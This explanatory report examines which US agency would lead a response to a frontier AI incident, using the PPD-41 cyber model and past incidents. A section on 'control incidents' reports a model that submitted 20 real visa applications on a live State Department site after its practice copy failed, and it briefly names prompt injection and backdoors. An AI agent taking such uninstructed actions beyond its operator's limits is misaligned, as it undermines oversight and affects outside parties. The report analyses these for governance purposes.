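# Who would lead the US response to a frontier AI incident: lead-agency designation and the PPD-41 cyber model

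## What does it mean for a federal agency to lead an emergency response?

The United States divides emergency response among many federal agencies, each with its own statutes, budget and staff, and a serious incident usually involves several at once. A lead agency is the one designated in advance, by law or by a president, to direct or coordinate the federal response to a given kind of emergency. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads the response to a hurricane that the president has declared a disaster. Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) names lead agencies for serious cyber incidents (White House, 2016). Choosing a lead agency is harder for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because an incident involving such a model could turn out to be a crime, an industrial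 accident or a threat to public health, and officials may have to start work before they know which.

### What the title brings, and what it leaves out

The fullest official list of a lead agency's duties is in Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which President Obama issued in November 2016 for domestic incidents that fall outside disaster law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the president designates a lead agency, or the agencies involved agree on one among themselves. The lead agency then appoints a senior response official, who brings the agencies together, sets objectives and priorities, looks for gaps in the response, coordinates with states and private companies, and speaks for the government to the public and the people affected.

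Much of leading a response consists of settling disagreements about who does what and with which resources. Cabinet departments do not generally take orders from one another, so disagreements that the lead agency cannot settle go to the White House, and ultimately to the president. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), the main directive on domestic incidents, makes two presidential assistants responsible for coordinating policy between agencies but gives them no authority to issue orders to those agencies.

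Being named the lead agency gives an agency limited power over other agencies. Robert Roller, a planning chief at FEMA, wrote in Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, that PPD-44 creates no new authorities, and that agencies' existing authorities usually prevent one cabinet secretary from directing the work of another. The designation also brings no money, so a lead agency that wants help from other agencies normally pays for it under the Economy Act, which lets agencies buy services from each other. FEMA supports other lead agencies on those terms, and it may reduce its help to protect its own statutory duties. Staff shortages could also limit that help. The Congressional Research Service cites an audit finding that FEMA entered the 2025 hurricane season with 12 percent of its incident management workforce available.

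The title of lead agency also does not let an agency compel a private company to hand over records or switch off a system. The agency can do so only if an existing statute gives it that power. For AI this is perhaps the most serious limit, because the company holds the model and the logs and employs most of the people who understand them.

The 2014 response to unaccompanied children arriving at the southern border is a fair example of what a lead agency does. President Obama and the Secretary of Homeland Security told FEMA to coordinate it. FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, brought together officials from Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Defense, Justice, State and the government's property agency, and FEMA published a joint plan. The border agency and the health department remained responsible for the children. FEMA had no beds of its own to offer and relied on other agencies'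 powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Fugate told senators that FEMA could convene everyone and use agreements between agencies to move funds to those with "capabilities, but not authorization or funding".

Emergency managers distinguish unity of effort from unity of command, in which one official gives orders to everybody. Under unity of effort, agencies keep their own chains of command and work to a shared plan. FEMA's *Course Overview* on the national response plan describes it in much the same terms. If soldiers are helping to evacuate a town, for example, the civilian coordinator can ask for trucks on a certain road by noon, but only the soldiers' own officers can order the trucks to move, because HSPD-5 leaves command of troops with the Secretary of Defense. The evacuation as a whole therefore has, at best, unity of effort, even though the army has unity of command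 within its own ranks. PPD-41 also calls for unity of effort among agencies in a cyber incident.

### Statute, executive order, directive

Three kinds of legal instrument can name a lead, and they differ mostly in how hard they are to undo.

A statute is the most durable way to designate a lead agency. The U.S. Code's *Authority and responsibilities* section for FEMA, for instance, directs the agency's administrator to "provide Federal leadership" for natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters. A president who dislikes such a provision has to persuade Congress to change it, which takes time. A House committee approved the FEMA Act, a bill to overhaul the agency, in September 2025. The Senate still had no companion bill in May 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service note on a presidential review of FEMA, and supporters were still testifying for the proposal in July,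 according to *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026). Congress can also attach new powers and money to the role, which a president acting alone can do only within existing law.

An executive order is a published instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use their powers and whom to cooperate with, but it cannot remove powers that Congress gave them. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), on state and local preparedness, contains the usual clause preserving those powers. Executive orders can also change quickly from one president to the next. On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, President Biden partly revoked an order that President Trump had signed in December 2020. Two months later, with Trump back in office, *Executive Order 14239* included Biden's order among the policies to be reviewed.

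Presidential directives rest on the same authority, though their name changes from one administration to the next. The practical difference is that a president need not publish them. PPD-44 was unclassified, but the White House at first gave it only to a small group of agencies, so many officials with duties under it could not read it, as Roller complained in Domestic Preparedness. Directives are also easy to amend. The closing paragraphs of HSPD-5 amend four earlier directives, mostly by replacing the name of one department or official with another.

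A directive can still be effective while it is in force. *How a little-known Trump directive reshaped the government's counterterrorism approach* (Haas, 2026) describes a national security memorandum that became the framework for federal investigations and prosecutions without a vote in Congress. A president could therefore name a lead for AI incidents quickly and with real effect inside government, though the next president could drop the arrangement as quickly.

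### The general rules for domestic emergencies

Any special arrangement for AI would add to existing rules for emergencies in general. The oldest of the main ones is the Stafford Act, which took its present name in 1988. It lets the president declare an "emergency" or a "major disaster". FEMA then coordinates the federal response and can issue mission assignments, which direct other agencies to do specific work, paid for from the Disaster Relief Fund. This makes FEMA the main exception to the earlier point that lead agencies have no money and little leverage over their peers.

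Whether an AI incident could unlock it depends on which declaration the president makes. A major disaster means a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A stolen model would not qualify, and a failed AI service would qualify only if it led to one of these. The definition of an emergency is much looser. It covers any occasion when the president determines that states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. That could include a severe AI incident, but presidents have often been sparing with declarations for man-made events. A Congressional Research Service study dated 24 June 2026, which gives both definitions as current law, records that President George H. W. Bush refused an emergency declaration for the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, and that President Biden refused Ohio a major disaster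 declaration after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine in 2023.

HSPD-5 reaches further, because it does not depend on a declaration. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management" and requires the Secretary to coordinate federal resources in terrorist attacks, major disasters and "other emergencies" when any one of four conditions holds:

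- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, asks for the Secretary's help;
- an incident overwhelms state and local authorities, and they ask for federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the president tells the Secretary to take charge.

The third condition is easy to meet, because almost any serious AI incident would involve more than one agency. The directive also does not define "other emergencies", so on a literal reading the Secretary of Homeland Security already has a coordinating role in many such incidents. Relying too heavily on that reading would be a mistake.

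The same directive does not change any agency's legal powers. It gives the Attorney General the lead in terrorism investigations and makes the Secretary of State responsible for the international side of a response. Roller, writing in Domestic Preparedness nearly twenty years after the directive was issued, found that since 2009 no Secretary of Homeland Security had taken overall responsibility for a major incident outside the department's core missions. PPD-44 grew out of the view that the department is a poor default lead, and that the agency with the most statutory authority over the type of incident should lead instead. That test works best where Congress has already given one agency most of the relevant powers.

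HSPD-5 is probably still in force. Executive Order 14239 directed the national security adviser to review it, along with PPD-44 and other preparedness policies, and to recommend revisions or rescissions within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described both HSPD-5 and PPD-44 as operative. The White House does not appear to have published a replacement for HSPD-5 by early December, but presidents can replace directives without publishing the new ones.

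The National Response Framework turns these rules into a working plan. It groups federal help into "emergency support functions", such as handling hazardous materials, and calls for the lead agency to use a common incident management system. The latest public edition dates from 2019. By its own terms, the framework is always in effect, with or without a Stafford Act declaration. It is doctrine, not a statute, although the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counts it as part of the national preparedness system that Congress required after Hurricane Katrina.

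However, Executive Order 14239 called for a move away from the framework's basic approach of planning for all hazards together, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes to the support functions. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The statutory definition is broader and includes preparation, protection, recovery and mitigation. The memorandum cannot amend that definition, but it may well affect what FEMA is willing to take on.

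### What counts as an AI incident

"AI incident" covers events that have little in common beyond the technology. For the purpose of deciding who leads, five kinds are worth keeping apart:

- People use AI to carry out an attack, as when a state runs a hacking campaign through several accounts with an AI provider.
- Someone steals a model, typically by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.
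- An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on its own in pursuit of a goal, breaks the limits its operator set without anyone telling it to. This is a control incident.
- A model helps somebody to make a biological weapon.
- A widely used AI service fails, and the hospitals, banks or utilities that rely on it fail too.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), workshop slides by staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a coarser division between incidents in which AI is the object and those in which it is the subject. The first group includes model theft and attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. The second includes misuse, such as state hacking operations and help with a bioweapon, and malfunction, such as operational failures in critical infrastructure. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for the first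 group and write separate recommendations for the second.

The division is useful, but a single incident may fall on both sides of it. A thief who steals a model can then use it to attack a power company, and to the company that attack looks like any other intrusion. The natural lead agency may therefore soon change as the incident develops.

### The federal definition of a control incident

Control incidents are the least familiar of the five, and the only kind the government has defined in detail. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for AI developers dated October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.

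The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

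NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which federal law defines as an event that unlawfully jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates or threatens to violate security rules. The system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But an agent could also move money without permission, contact outsiders or operate physical machinery in unauthorised ways, and the agencies treat these events as control incidents that may fall outside the cyber domain. The boundary is a little blurry, because an agent that breaches its operator's security policy arguably also meets the second half of the cybersecurity definition.

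Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the definition to a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site, so Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident. It is less clear whether the incident was "significant", because the department processed none of the applications and the guidance leaves a common severity score to future work. A rule about who leads would need a severity threshold, because without one it would require several agencies to respond to incidents as minor as this.

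The guidance calls an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. An agent that obeys commands an attacker has hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, is therefore following instructions. So is a model acting on a back door that somebody deliberately built into it. NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat either kind of action as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for engineers working out what went wrong, but it is less useful to an official deciding who should take charge in the first hours. An agent obeying an attacker and an agent acting unprompted can do the same damage and leave similar traces, and telling them apart may take a full investigation.

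## What did PPD-41 set up for cyber incidents?

President Obama signed PPD-41 on 26 July 2016. The directive divides the federal response to a serious cyber incident into separate jobs and names a lead agency for each, so no single agency leads the whole response. The government has since renamed, replaced or dissolved several of the offices that PPD-41 relies on, but the basic division of labour was probably still in force in early December 2026.

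### Why the White House wrote it

Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, announced the directive at a conference in New York after two years of damaging attacks. Her speech, *Remarks by APHSCT Lisa O. Monaco* (Monaco, 2016), cited North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. She also mentioned hospitals hit by ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. The number of incidents reported to DHS each year had more than doubled since 2009.

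Victims often did not know which agency to contact. Monaco said companies and citizens kept asking, "who do I call for help?" MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, reported that a hearing earlier that month had found the same confusion among small businesses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) also lists companies' requests for clarity as one reason for the directive. The hack of the Democratic National Committee was in the news at the time, but officials had been working on the directive for much longer, according to the Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016).

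### Which incidents it covers

PPD-41, published as the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computer systems, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The danger must be actual or imminent, although an exploitable security flaw may count before anyone has exploited it. The definition does not require an attacker, and the directive's opening lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity.

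A significant cyber incident is one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to the country's economy, foreign relations or national security, or to civil liberties, public confidence, or Americans' health and safety. Officials can therefore act before any harm occurs. Several related attacks that would each be minor may also be significant as a group. A breach at a federal agency counts automatically if it is a "major incident" under the separate law on federal information security.

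Five principles apply to every cyber incident, significant or not:

- Shared responsibility: individuals, companies and government agencies all have a part in preventing and managing incidents.
- Risk-based response: the government matches its effort to the risk that the incident poses to the victim and the country.
- Respect for affected entities: responders protect the victim's sensitive information and generally leave it to the victim to inform the public and other companies.
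- Unity of governmental effort: the first federal agency to learn of an incident rapidly notifies the other relevant agencies.
- Restoration and recovery: responders balance the needs of an investigation against the victim's need to get back to work.

The duty to notify other agencies is perhaps the most practical of these. Under PPD-41, a company can still report an incident to any of several agencies, but its choice matters much less if the agency it contacts passes the report on.

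### Who leads what

PPD-41 divides the response to a cyber incident into separate jobs, called "lines of effort", which agencies carry out at the same time. The lines of effort apply to all cyber incidents, but the directive designates lead agencies only for significant ones.

The Justice Department leads threat response through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which brings together more than 20 law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies. Threat response includes investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, working out who was responsible, linking related incidents, finding other victims and disrupting the attackers. Monaco explained that the FBI leads partly because responders often cannot tell at first whether the attacker is a foreign state or a criminal. The FBI investigates both, so responders can begin before they know which it is.

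DHS leads asset response. In 2016 it did so through the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC), its operations centre for cyber incidents. Asset responders help the victim find the intruder, repair systems and close the security hole. They also look for other organisations with the same weakness and assess whether the damage could spread through an industry or region. In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said threat response "essentially involves investigating the crime", while asset response helps the victim recover and keeps the incident from spreading. The two overlap because both sets of responders talk to the victim, explain what federal help is available and pass on what they learn.

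ODNI leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC). CTIIC's analysts were to combine reports from different agencies, identify trends and gaps in knowledge, and look for ways to weaken an adversary's capabilities. The centre was a year old when Obama signed PPD-41. Monaco said that before it opened, no single government office was responsible for combining intelligence on cyber threats, and she compared this with the handling of terrorist threats before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

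When the victim is a federal agency, that agency leads a fourth line of effort, which covers the effects on its own operations, staff and customers. This includes keeping services running, meeting legal duties to notify people, and answering questions from reporters and Congress. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) leaves the decision to restart a system with the agency that owns it, even when the incident affects several agencies or a public service. In those cases, the White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response give the agency a joint written recommendation.

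Under two exceptions in the annex, the Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the military's information network, and the Director of National Intelligence manages both on the intelligence agencies' networks.

### When the victim is a private company

Under PPD-41, the federal government "typically will not play a role" in managing the effects of an incident on a private company's business. The FBI can investigate and DHS can offer technical help, but the company runs and pays for its own recovery and deals with its customers. If the company belongs to a critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or health care, the federal agency responsible for that sector coordinates the government's efforts to understand how the disruption could affect services people depend on.

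DHS's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which turns PPD-41 into more detailed guidance, treats reporting by companies as voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires it. Under the plan, victims can contact any of several agencies, including FBI field offices, the Secret Service, DHS's cyber centre and the agency for their sector.

As with lead roles generally, the designation gives the FBI and DHS no new powers over a company. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that some observers still doubted whether existing law was adequate for responding to cyber threats, a doubt that a directive could not have resolved.

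### Three levels of coordination

Three lead agencies need some way of working together, and the directive and its annex provide for this at three levels.

The Cyber Response Group (CRG), part of the National Security Council (NSC) system, handles policy. Under the annex, the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor chairs the group. Its regular participants include the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The CRG receives updates on significant incidents, weighs options, plans public messages and settles disputes that agencies cannot resolve at lower levels. If it needs higher guidance, it makes recommendations to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials.

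A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) handles operations and, unlike the CRG, lasts for only one incident. It normally consists of the three lead agencies and the agencies for any affected sectors. States, foreign governments and companies may join when the incident requires it. The UCG sets shared priorities, plans the response and coordinates what agencies tell the public. Agencies work together through the UCG but keep control of their own staff and equipment, unless their heads agree to hand over control of some of them.

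In the field, FBI and DHS staff must coordinate with each other and with the victim, and may work from the victim's premises.

The directive provides three ways to form a UCG:

- The NSC's Principals Committee (cabinet secretaries), its Deputies Committee or the CRG directs agencies to form one.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the CRG, including agencies for the relevant sectors, request one.
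- A significant cyber incident affects critical infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as capable of causing "catastrophic regional or national effects" if a cyber incident hit it. Agencies must then form a UCG.

A significant incident therefore does not automatically lead to a UCG. DHS's plan says only that the government "may" form one in such a case. The White House's fact sheet suggests otherwise, describing a "significant" rating as the trigger for PPD-41's coordination mechanisms, but DHS's wording fits the text of the directive better.

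A UCG dissolves when threat and asset response no longer need enhanced coordination procedures, or when one agency can manage what remains on its own. Enhanced coordination procedures are each agency's plans for an incident that exceeds its normal capacity, and they include extra staff, facilities and a trained senior executive to oversee its part in the UCG. After the UCG dissolves, the chair of the CRG orders a review, and the CRG should have the report within 30 days.

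### The severity scale

The White House released a severity scale with the directive, so that all agencies would mean the same thing by a serious incident. DHS's plan gives the definitions:

| Level | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1 (low) | Unlikely to affect national or economic security, foreign relations, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health or safety |
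| 2 (medium) | May affect one of these |
| 3 (high) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these |
| 4 (severe) | Likely to have a significant impact on one of these, other than public confidence |
| 5 (emergency) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government security or American lives |

An incident counts as "significant" from level 3 upward. Level 2 is distinguished from level 3 by the words "may" and "likely", and the scale doesn't define either word by number of victims, sum of money or length of outage. Officials therefore have to use their judgement, often on the first day, when they know least. Under the 2016 plan, the FBI-linked task force, DHS's cyber centre and ODNI's cyber centre decide the level jointly, and DHS may ask the affected industry for its view. Emergency managers used to natural disasters may misread the scale, because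 FEMA's national coordination centre numbers its activation levels the other way round, with 1 as the most serious.

### An invented case: ransomware in a hospital chain

Suppose a chain of 40 hospitals in three states finds its patient records locked at 3 a.m. on a Monday. In the first hours, the chain's own staff would disconnect computers, switch to paper charts and send some ambulances elsewhere. No federal agency would direct this work. The times that follow are also invented, since PPD-41 sets few deadlines.

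At 5 a.m. the chain's head of security calls the local FBI field office. She could instead have called DHS or the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which is responsible for the health sector. The FBI must notify both, and does so within the hour.

By 10 a.m. FBI agents are copying infected disks as evidence, DHS specialists are looking for how the intruders got in, and HHS is asking how many emergency rooms are turning patients away. The hospitals want to wipe their servers and restore them from backups, but the agents want the servers left alone until they finish. Under PPD-41, responders are to balance investigative needs against public health and a quick return to normal operations. For a hospital, that probably means restoring the most urgent systems first and preserving what evidence they can.

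At noon the three federal centres share information and rate the incident level 2. The attack may affect public health, but they do not yet think demonstrable harm is likely, so agencies keep following their ordinary procedures.

At 5 p.m. ODNI's analysts link the ransomware to a foreign criminal group that has hit two other hospital chains the same day. Together, the attacks now look likely to harm patients, so the centres raise the rating to level 3. DHS and HHS each ask for a UCG, and their two requests are enough to form one. If the Secretary of Homeland Security had already identified one of the chains as infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region, agencies would have had to form a UCG even without a request.

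The UCG first meets at 8 p.m., 17 hours after the attack. DHS wants to publish technical details of the ransomware so that other hospitals can block it. The FBI wants to wait a day because publication would warn the attackers that investigators have found their servers. Neither agency can overrule the other, so they take the dispute that night to the CRG, which can seek higher guidance if needed. The hospital chain decides for itself whether to pay the ransom, and PPD-41 doesn't give any lead agency a veto over that decision.

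By 3 a.m. on Tuesday, state officials are moving intensive care patients to other hospitals. PPD-41 does not govern the response to the incident's physical effects. If federal agencies have set up a separate group to manage them, the UCG combines with it.

Nine days later the hospitals are running normally. The UCG dissolves because the FBI can handle the remaining work alone, although its investigation may continue for years.

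Reporting cyber incidents to CISA may soon stop being voluntary for many infrastructure operators. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law depends on a detailed rule, which CISA postponed to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). In late September 2026, the National Cyber Director described the effort to make the final rules fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

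### What has become of the offices it named

PPD-41 describes the government of 2016, and almost every part of the machinery has changed since.

DHS still leads asset response, but now through CISA, which Congress created in 2018. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) names CISA as the lead rather than the old centre. In November 2026 the administration was still looking for a permanent head of CISA, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

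The agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector, which PPD-41 calls sector-specific agencies, are now called sector risk management agencies. Their role in a response is much the same in the 2024 draft. They bring knowledge of their industry to the UCG and help affected companies. The annex had assigned DHS ten of the 16 sectors, alone or jointly, including information technology.

PPD-41 gives no role to the National Cyber Director, because Congress created that White House post later, in 2021. The director, Sean Cairncross, left in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security and losing favour with the president, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). President Trump first chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to fill in, then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. A nominee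 cannot hold the same post in an acting capacity, so the White House turned to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* (Geller, 23 November 2026). Clayton, who was already leading the president's AI task force, now heads the lead agency for intelligence support and, for now, the White House cyber office.

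DHS circulated a first draft of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2009, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, but finished the plan only after PPD-41 ordered one within 180 days. CISA (2024) released a draft update on 16 December 2024 and later extended the comment period to 14 February 2025. The draft would start coordinating agencies at level 2 and have CRG members decide severity by consensus, with the NSC deciding if they could not agree. It also takes account of a fund that Congress set up for serious cyber incidents, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can open when other resources are likely to fall short. The fund at least partly addresses the lack of money that usually comes with a lead role. CISA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the 2016 plan remains the latest complete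 one.

ODNI's cyber centre, CTIIC, has changed the most. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would cut ODNI's staff by nearly half. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called CTIIC redundant, said reducing it would save $10 million a year, and moved its core functions to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate and the National Intelligence Council. According to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, this meant dissolving the centre. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that CTIIC was critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments. PPD-41 still makes ODNI the lead for intelligence support, but it tells ODNI to act through CTIIC, which ODNI has since broken up. The centre's analysts could still do the work from elsewhere, though other agencies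 may find it harder to know whom to contact.

The Justice Department's role has changed less, although DHS now shares some of the work of disrupting attackers. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a new programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with one executive director from each department, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

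### Whether PPD-41 is still in force

PPD-41 was in force in December 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), four people familiar with the administration's plans expected it to re-examine the directive, including its lead agencies and coordination structures, after releasing a new cyber strategy, but warned that the plans could change. The White House released the strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

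No replacement for PPD-41 appears to have been published by early December 2026. In June, the White House revised its policy on the security of military, intelligence and other national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinds a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, but does not rescind PPD-41. An unpublished change is possible, but the FBI, CISA and ODNI would probably still take the lead roles that PPD-41 assigns if a major cyber incident happened now.

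## How has the PPD-41 arrangement worked in real cyber incidents?

The White House wrote PPD-41 so that agencies and victims would know before an incident who does what. In the large incidents since December 2020, the directive probably helped agencies organise quickly. There is much less evidence that it limited the damage.

| Incident | Came to light | Coordinating body | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
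| SolarWinds | December 2020 | UCG, formed within days | FBI, CISA and ODNI |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2021 | UCG, formed the same month | FBI, CISA and ODNI, with companies taking part |
| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | White House "interagency response group" | Energy Department |
| Salt Typhoon | September 2024 | UCG, reportedly formed on 8 October | FBI, CISA and ODNI |
| PHP flaws | October 2026 | Unclear | CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued warnings |

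### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019 and used Orion to get into customers' networks, including those of nine federal agencies. FireEye, a private security company, found the campaign in December 2020.

CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* says that the FBI, CISA and ODNI formed a Unified Coordination Group within days, citing PPD-41. The three agencies do not appear to have argued in public about their roles, although Senator Rob Portman, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, later complained of "some pointing of fingers".

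It is less clear who steered the group. The December announcement says the three agencies formed it themselves. CISA's second *Joint Statement* (2021), from 5 January, says NSC staff formed it on behalf of President Trump. In March, Christopher DeRusha, the government's chief information security officer, told senators that NSC staff led the UCG. White House staff probably did more to steer the group than the text of PPD-41 suggests.

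The main official review is GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), which covers both SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange. Agencies told GAO that a central forum improved coordination among themselves and with companies. They also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that they could collect only limited evidence because some agencies had preserved more data than others. A lead agency can't fill those evidence gaps by requesting logs that were never kept.

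GAO set out to identify the lessons agencies had learned, so these findings are largely the agencies' views of their own work. Favourable findings therefore deserve more caution than unfavourable ones, which agencies have little reason to invent. Carolyn Maloney, who then chaired the House oversight committee, drew a harsher conclusion from the same review, saying there were "still significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond to advanced attacks (House Oversight Committee, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

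The breached agencies had to assess the attack's effects on their networks themselves, and many lacked the skills. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate committee, called this approach "haphazard", according to the Internet Security Alliance's *Federal officials stress unprecedented levels of coordination*. CISA issued emergency directives and the UCG agencies supplied guidance and tools, but a weak agency could still struggle to use them.

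Agencies also judged the same campaign differently. The government as a whole was treating it as a significant cyber incident, but the health department decided that its own breach was not a "major incident" because it believed it had lost no data. The Commerce Department found enough to require it to notify Congress. Peters complained that he had learned little from either department, according to CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn't tell CISA about ransomware incident*, which covers a hearing on both attacks.

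Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, closed both UCGs on 19 April 2021. In the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), she credited the FBI and the Justice Department, as part of the SolarWinds group, with quickly narrowing the number of victims outside government from a worst case of 16,800 to fewer than 100. The higher figure counted organisations that might have been exposed, and investigators worked out that the hackers had targeted and exploited fewer than 100 of them.

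That was still useful because responders could then concentrate on the organisations in real trouble, but PPD-41 may have contributed only a little to it. Tonya Ugoretz, a senior FBI cyber official, told senators that the government would not have known who most of the victims were without legal process, tips from third parties and the victims' cooperation. The FBI had those legal powers and contacts before PPD-41 gave it a lead role.

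### Microsoft Exchange

In March 2021, while the SolarWinds response was still under way, Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, its email software. The White House later linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. Installing Microsoft's patch did not always keep the hackers out, because they could leave behind web shells, small programs that let them back in even after the flaws were fixed.

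The same three agencies formed the core of a second UCG, again with support from the NSA. This time several companies took part, at both executive and technical levels. The agencies told GAO that companies were more closely involved than in any earlier UCG and that working with them had made the response more efficient.

Neuberger credited the companies' involvement with speeding up Microsoft's release of a one-click tool that helped victims patch and clean their servers. But Microsoft had its own strong reasons to repair its product, and the White House did not estimate how long the tool would have taken without a UCG. CISA also developed a way to track how many exposed servers still needed patches, so the group could see whether its efforts were working. Neuberger cited "vastly increased patching" as a reason to close the group, though her statement gives no figures for Exchange.

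SC Magazine's *White House closes SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange focus groups, signaling return to normalcy* describes the groups' closure as a possible sign that the system for coordinating agencies was working again, after many had come to see it as "atrophied". PPD-41 was in force throughout that decline, so the directive evidently needs experienced staff and regular use to work well.

### Colonial Pipeline

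Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it found ransomware on its office systems and shut down the pipeline. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations ran out.

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. The FBI said it would bring CISA into a call later in the day, and CISA joined just after noon, according to testimony by Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). This is how PPD-41's duty to notify other agencies should work, because Colonial had to make only one call to involve both agencies.

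Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators on 11 May that Colonial Pipeline had not contacted his agency directly. "We were brought in by the FBI," he said, in testimony quoted by ABC 17 News. He did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA on its own. Four days after the attack, CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies, although Wales said this was not surprising so early in an investigation.

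Blount disputed part of this in June. "If the FBI had not called [CISA], we would have," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021). He also said that Colonial gave the FBI and CISA many technical signs of the intrusion during the response, and that CISA had published some of them for other operators. His claim that Colonial would have called CISA can't be tested, but in both accounts CISA first heard of the attack from the FBI. Wales's testimony suggests that CISA received this warning promptly but without the technical details.

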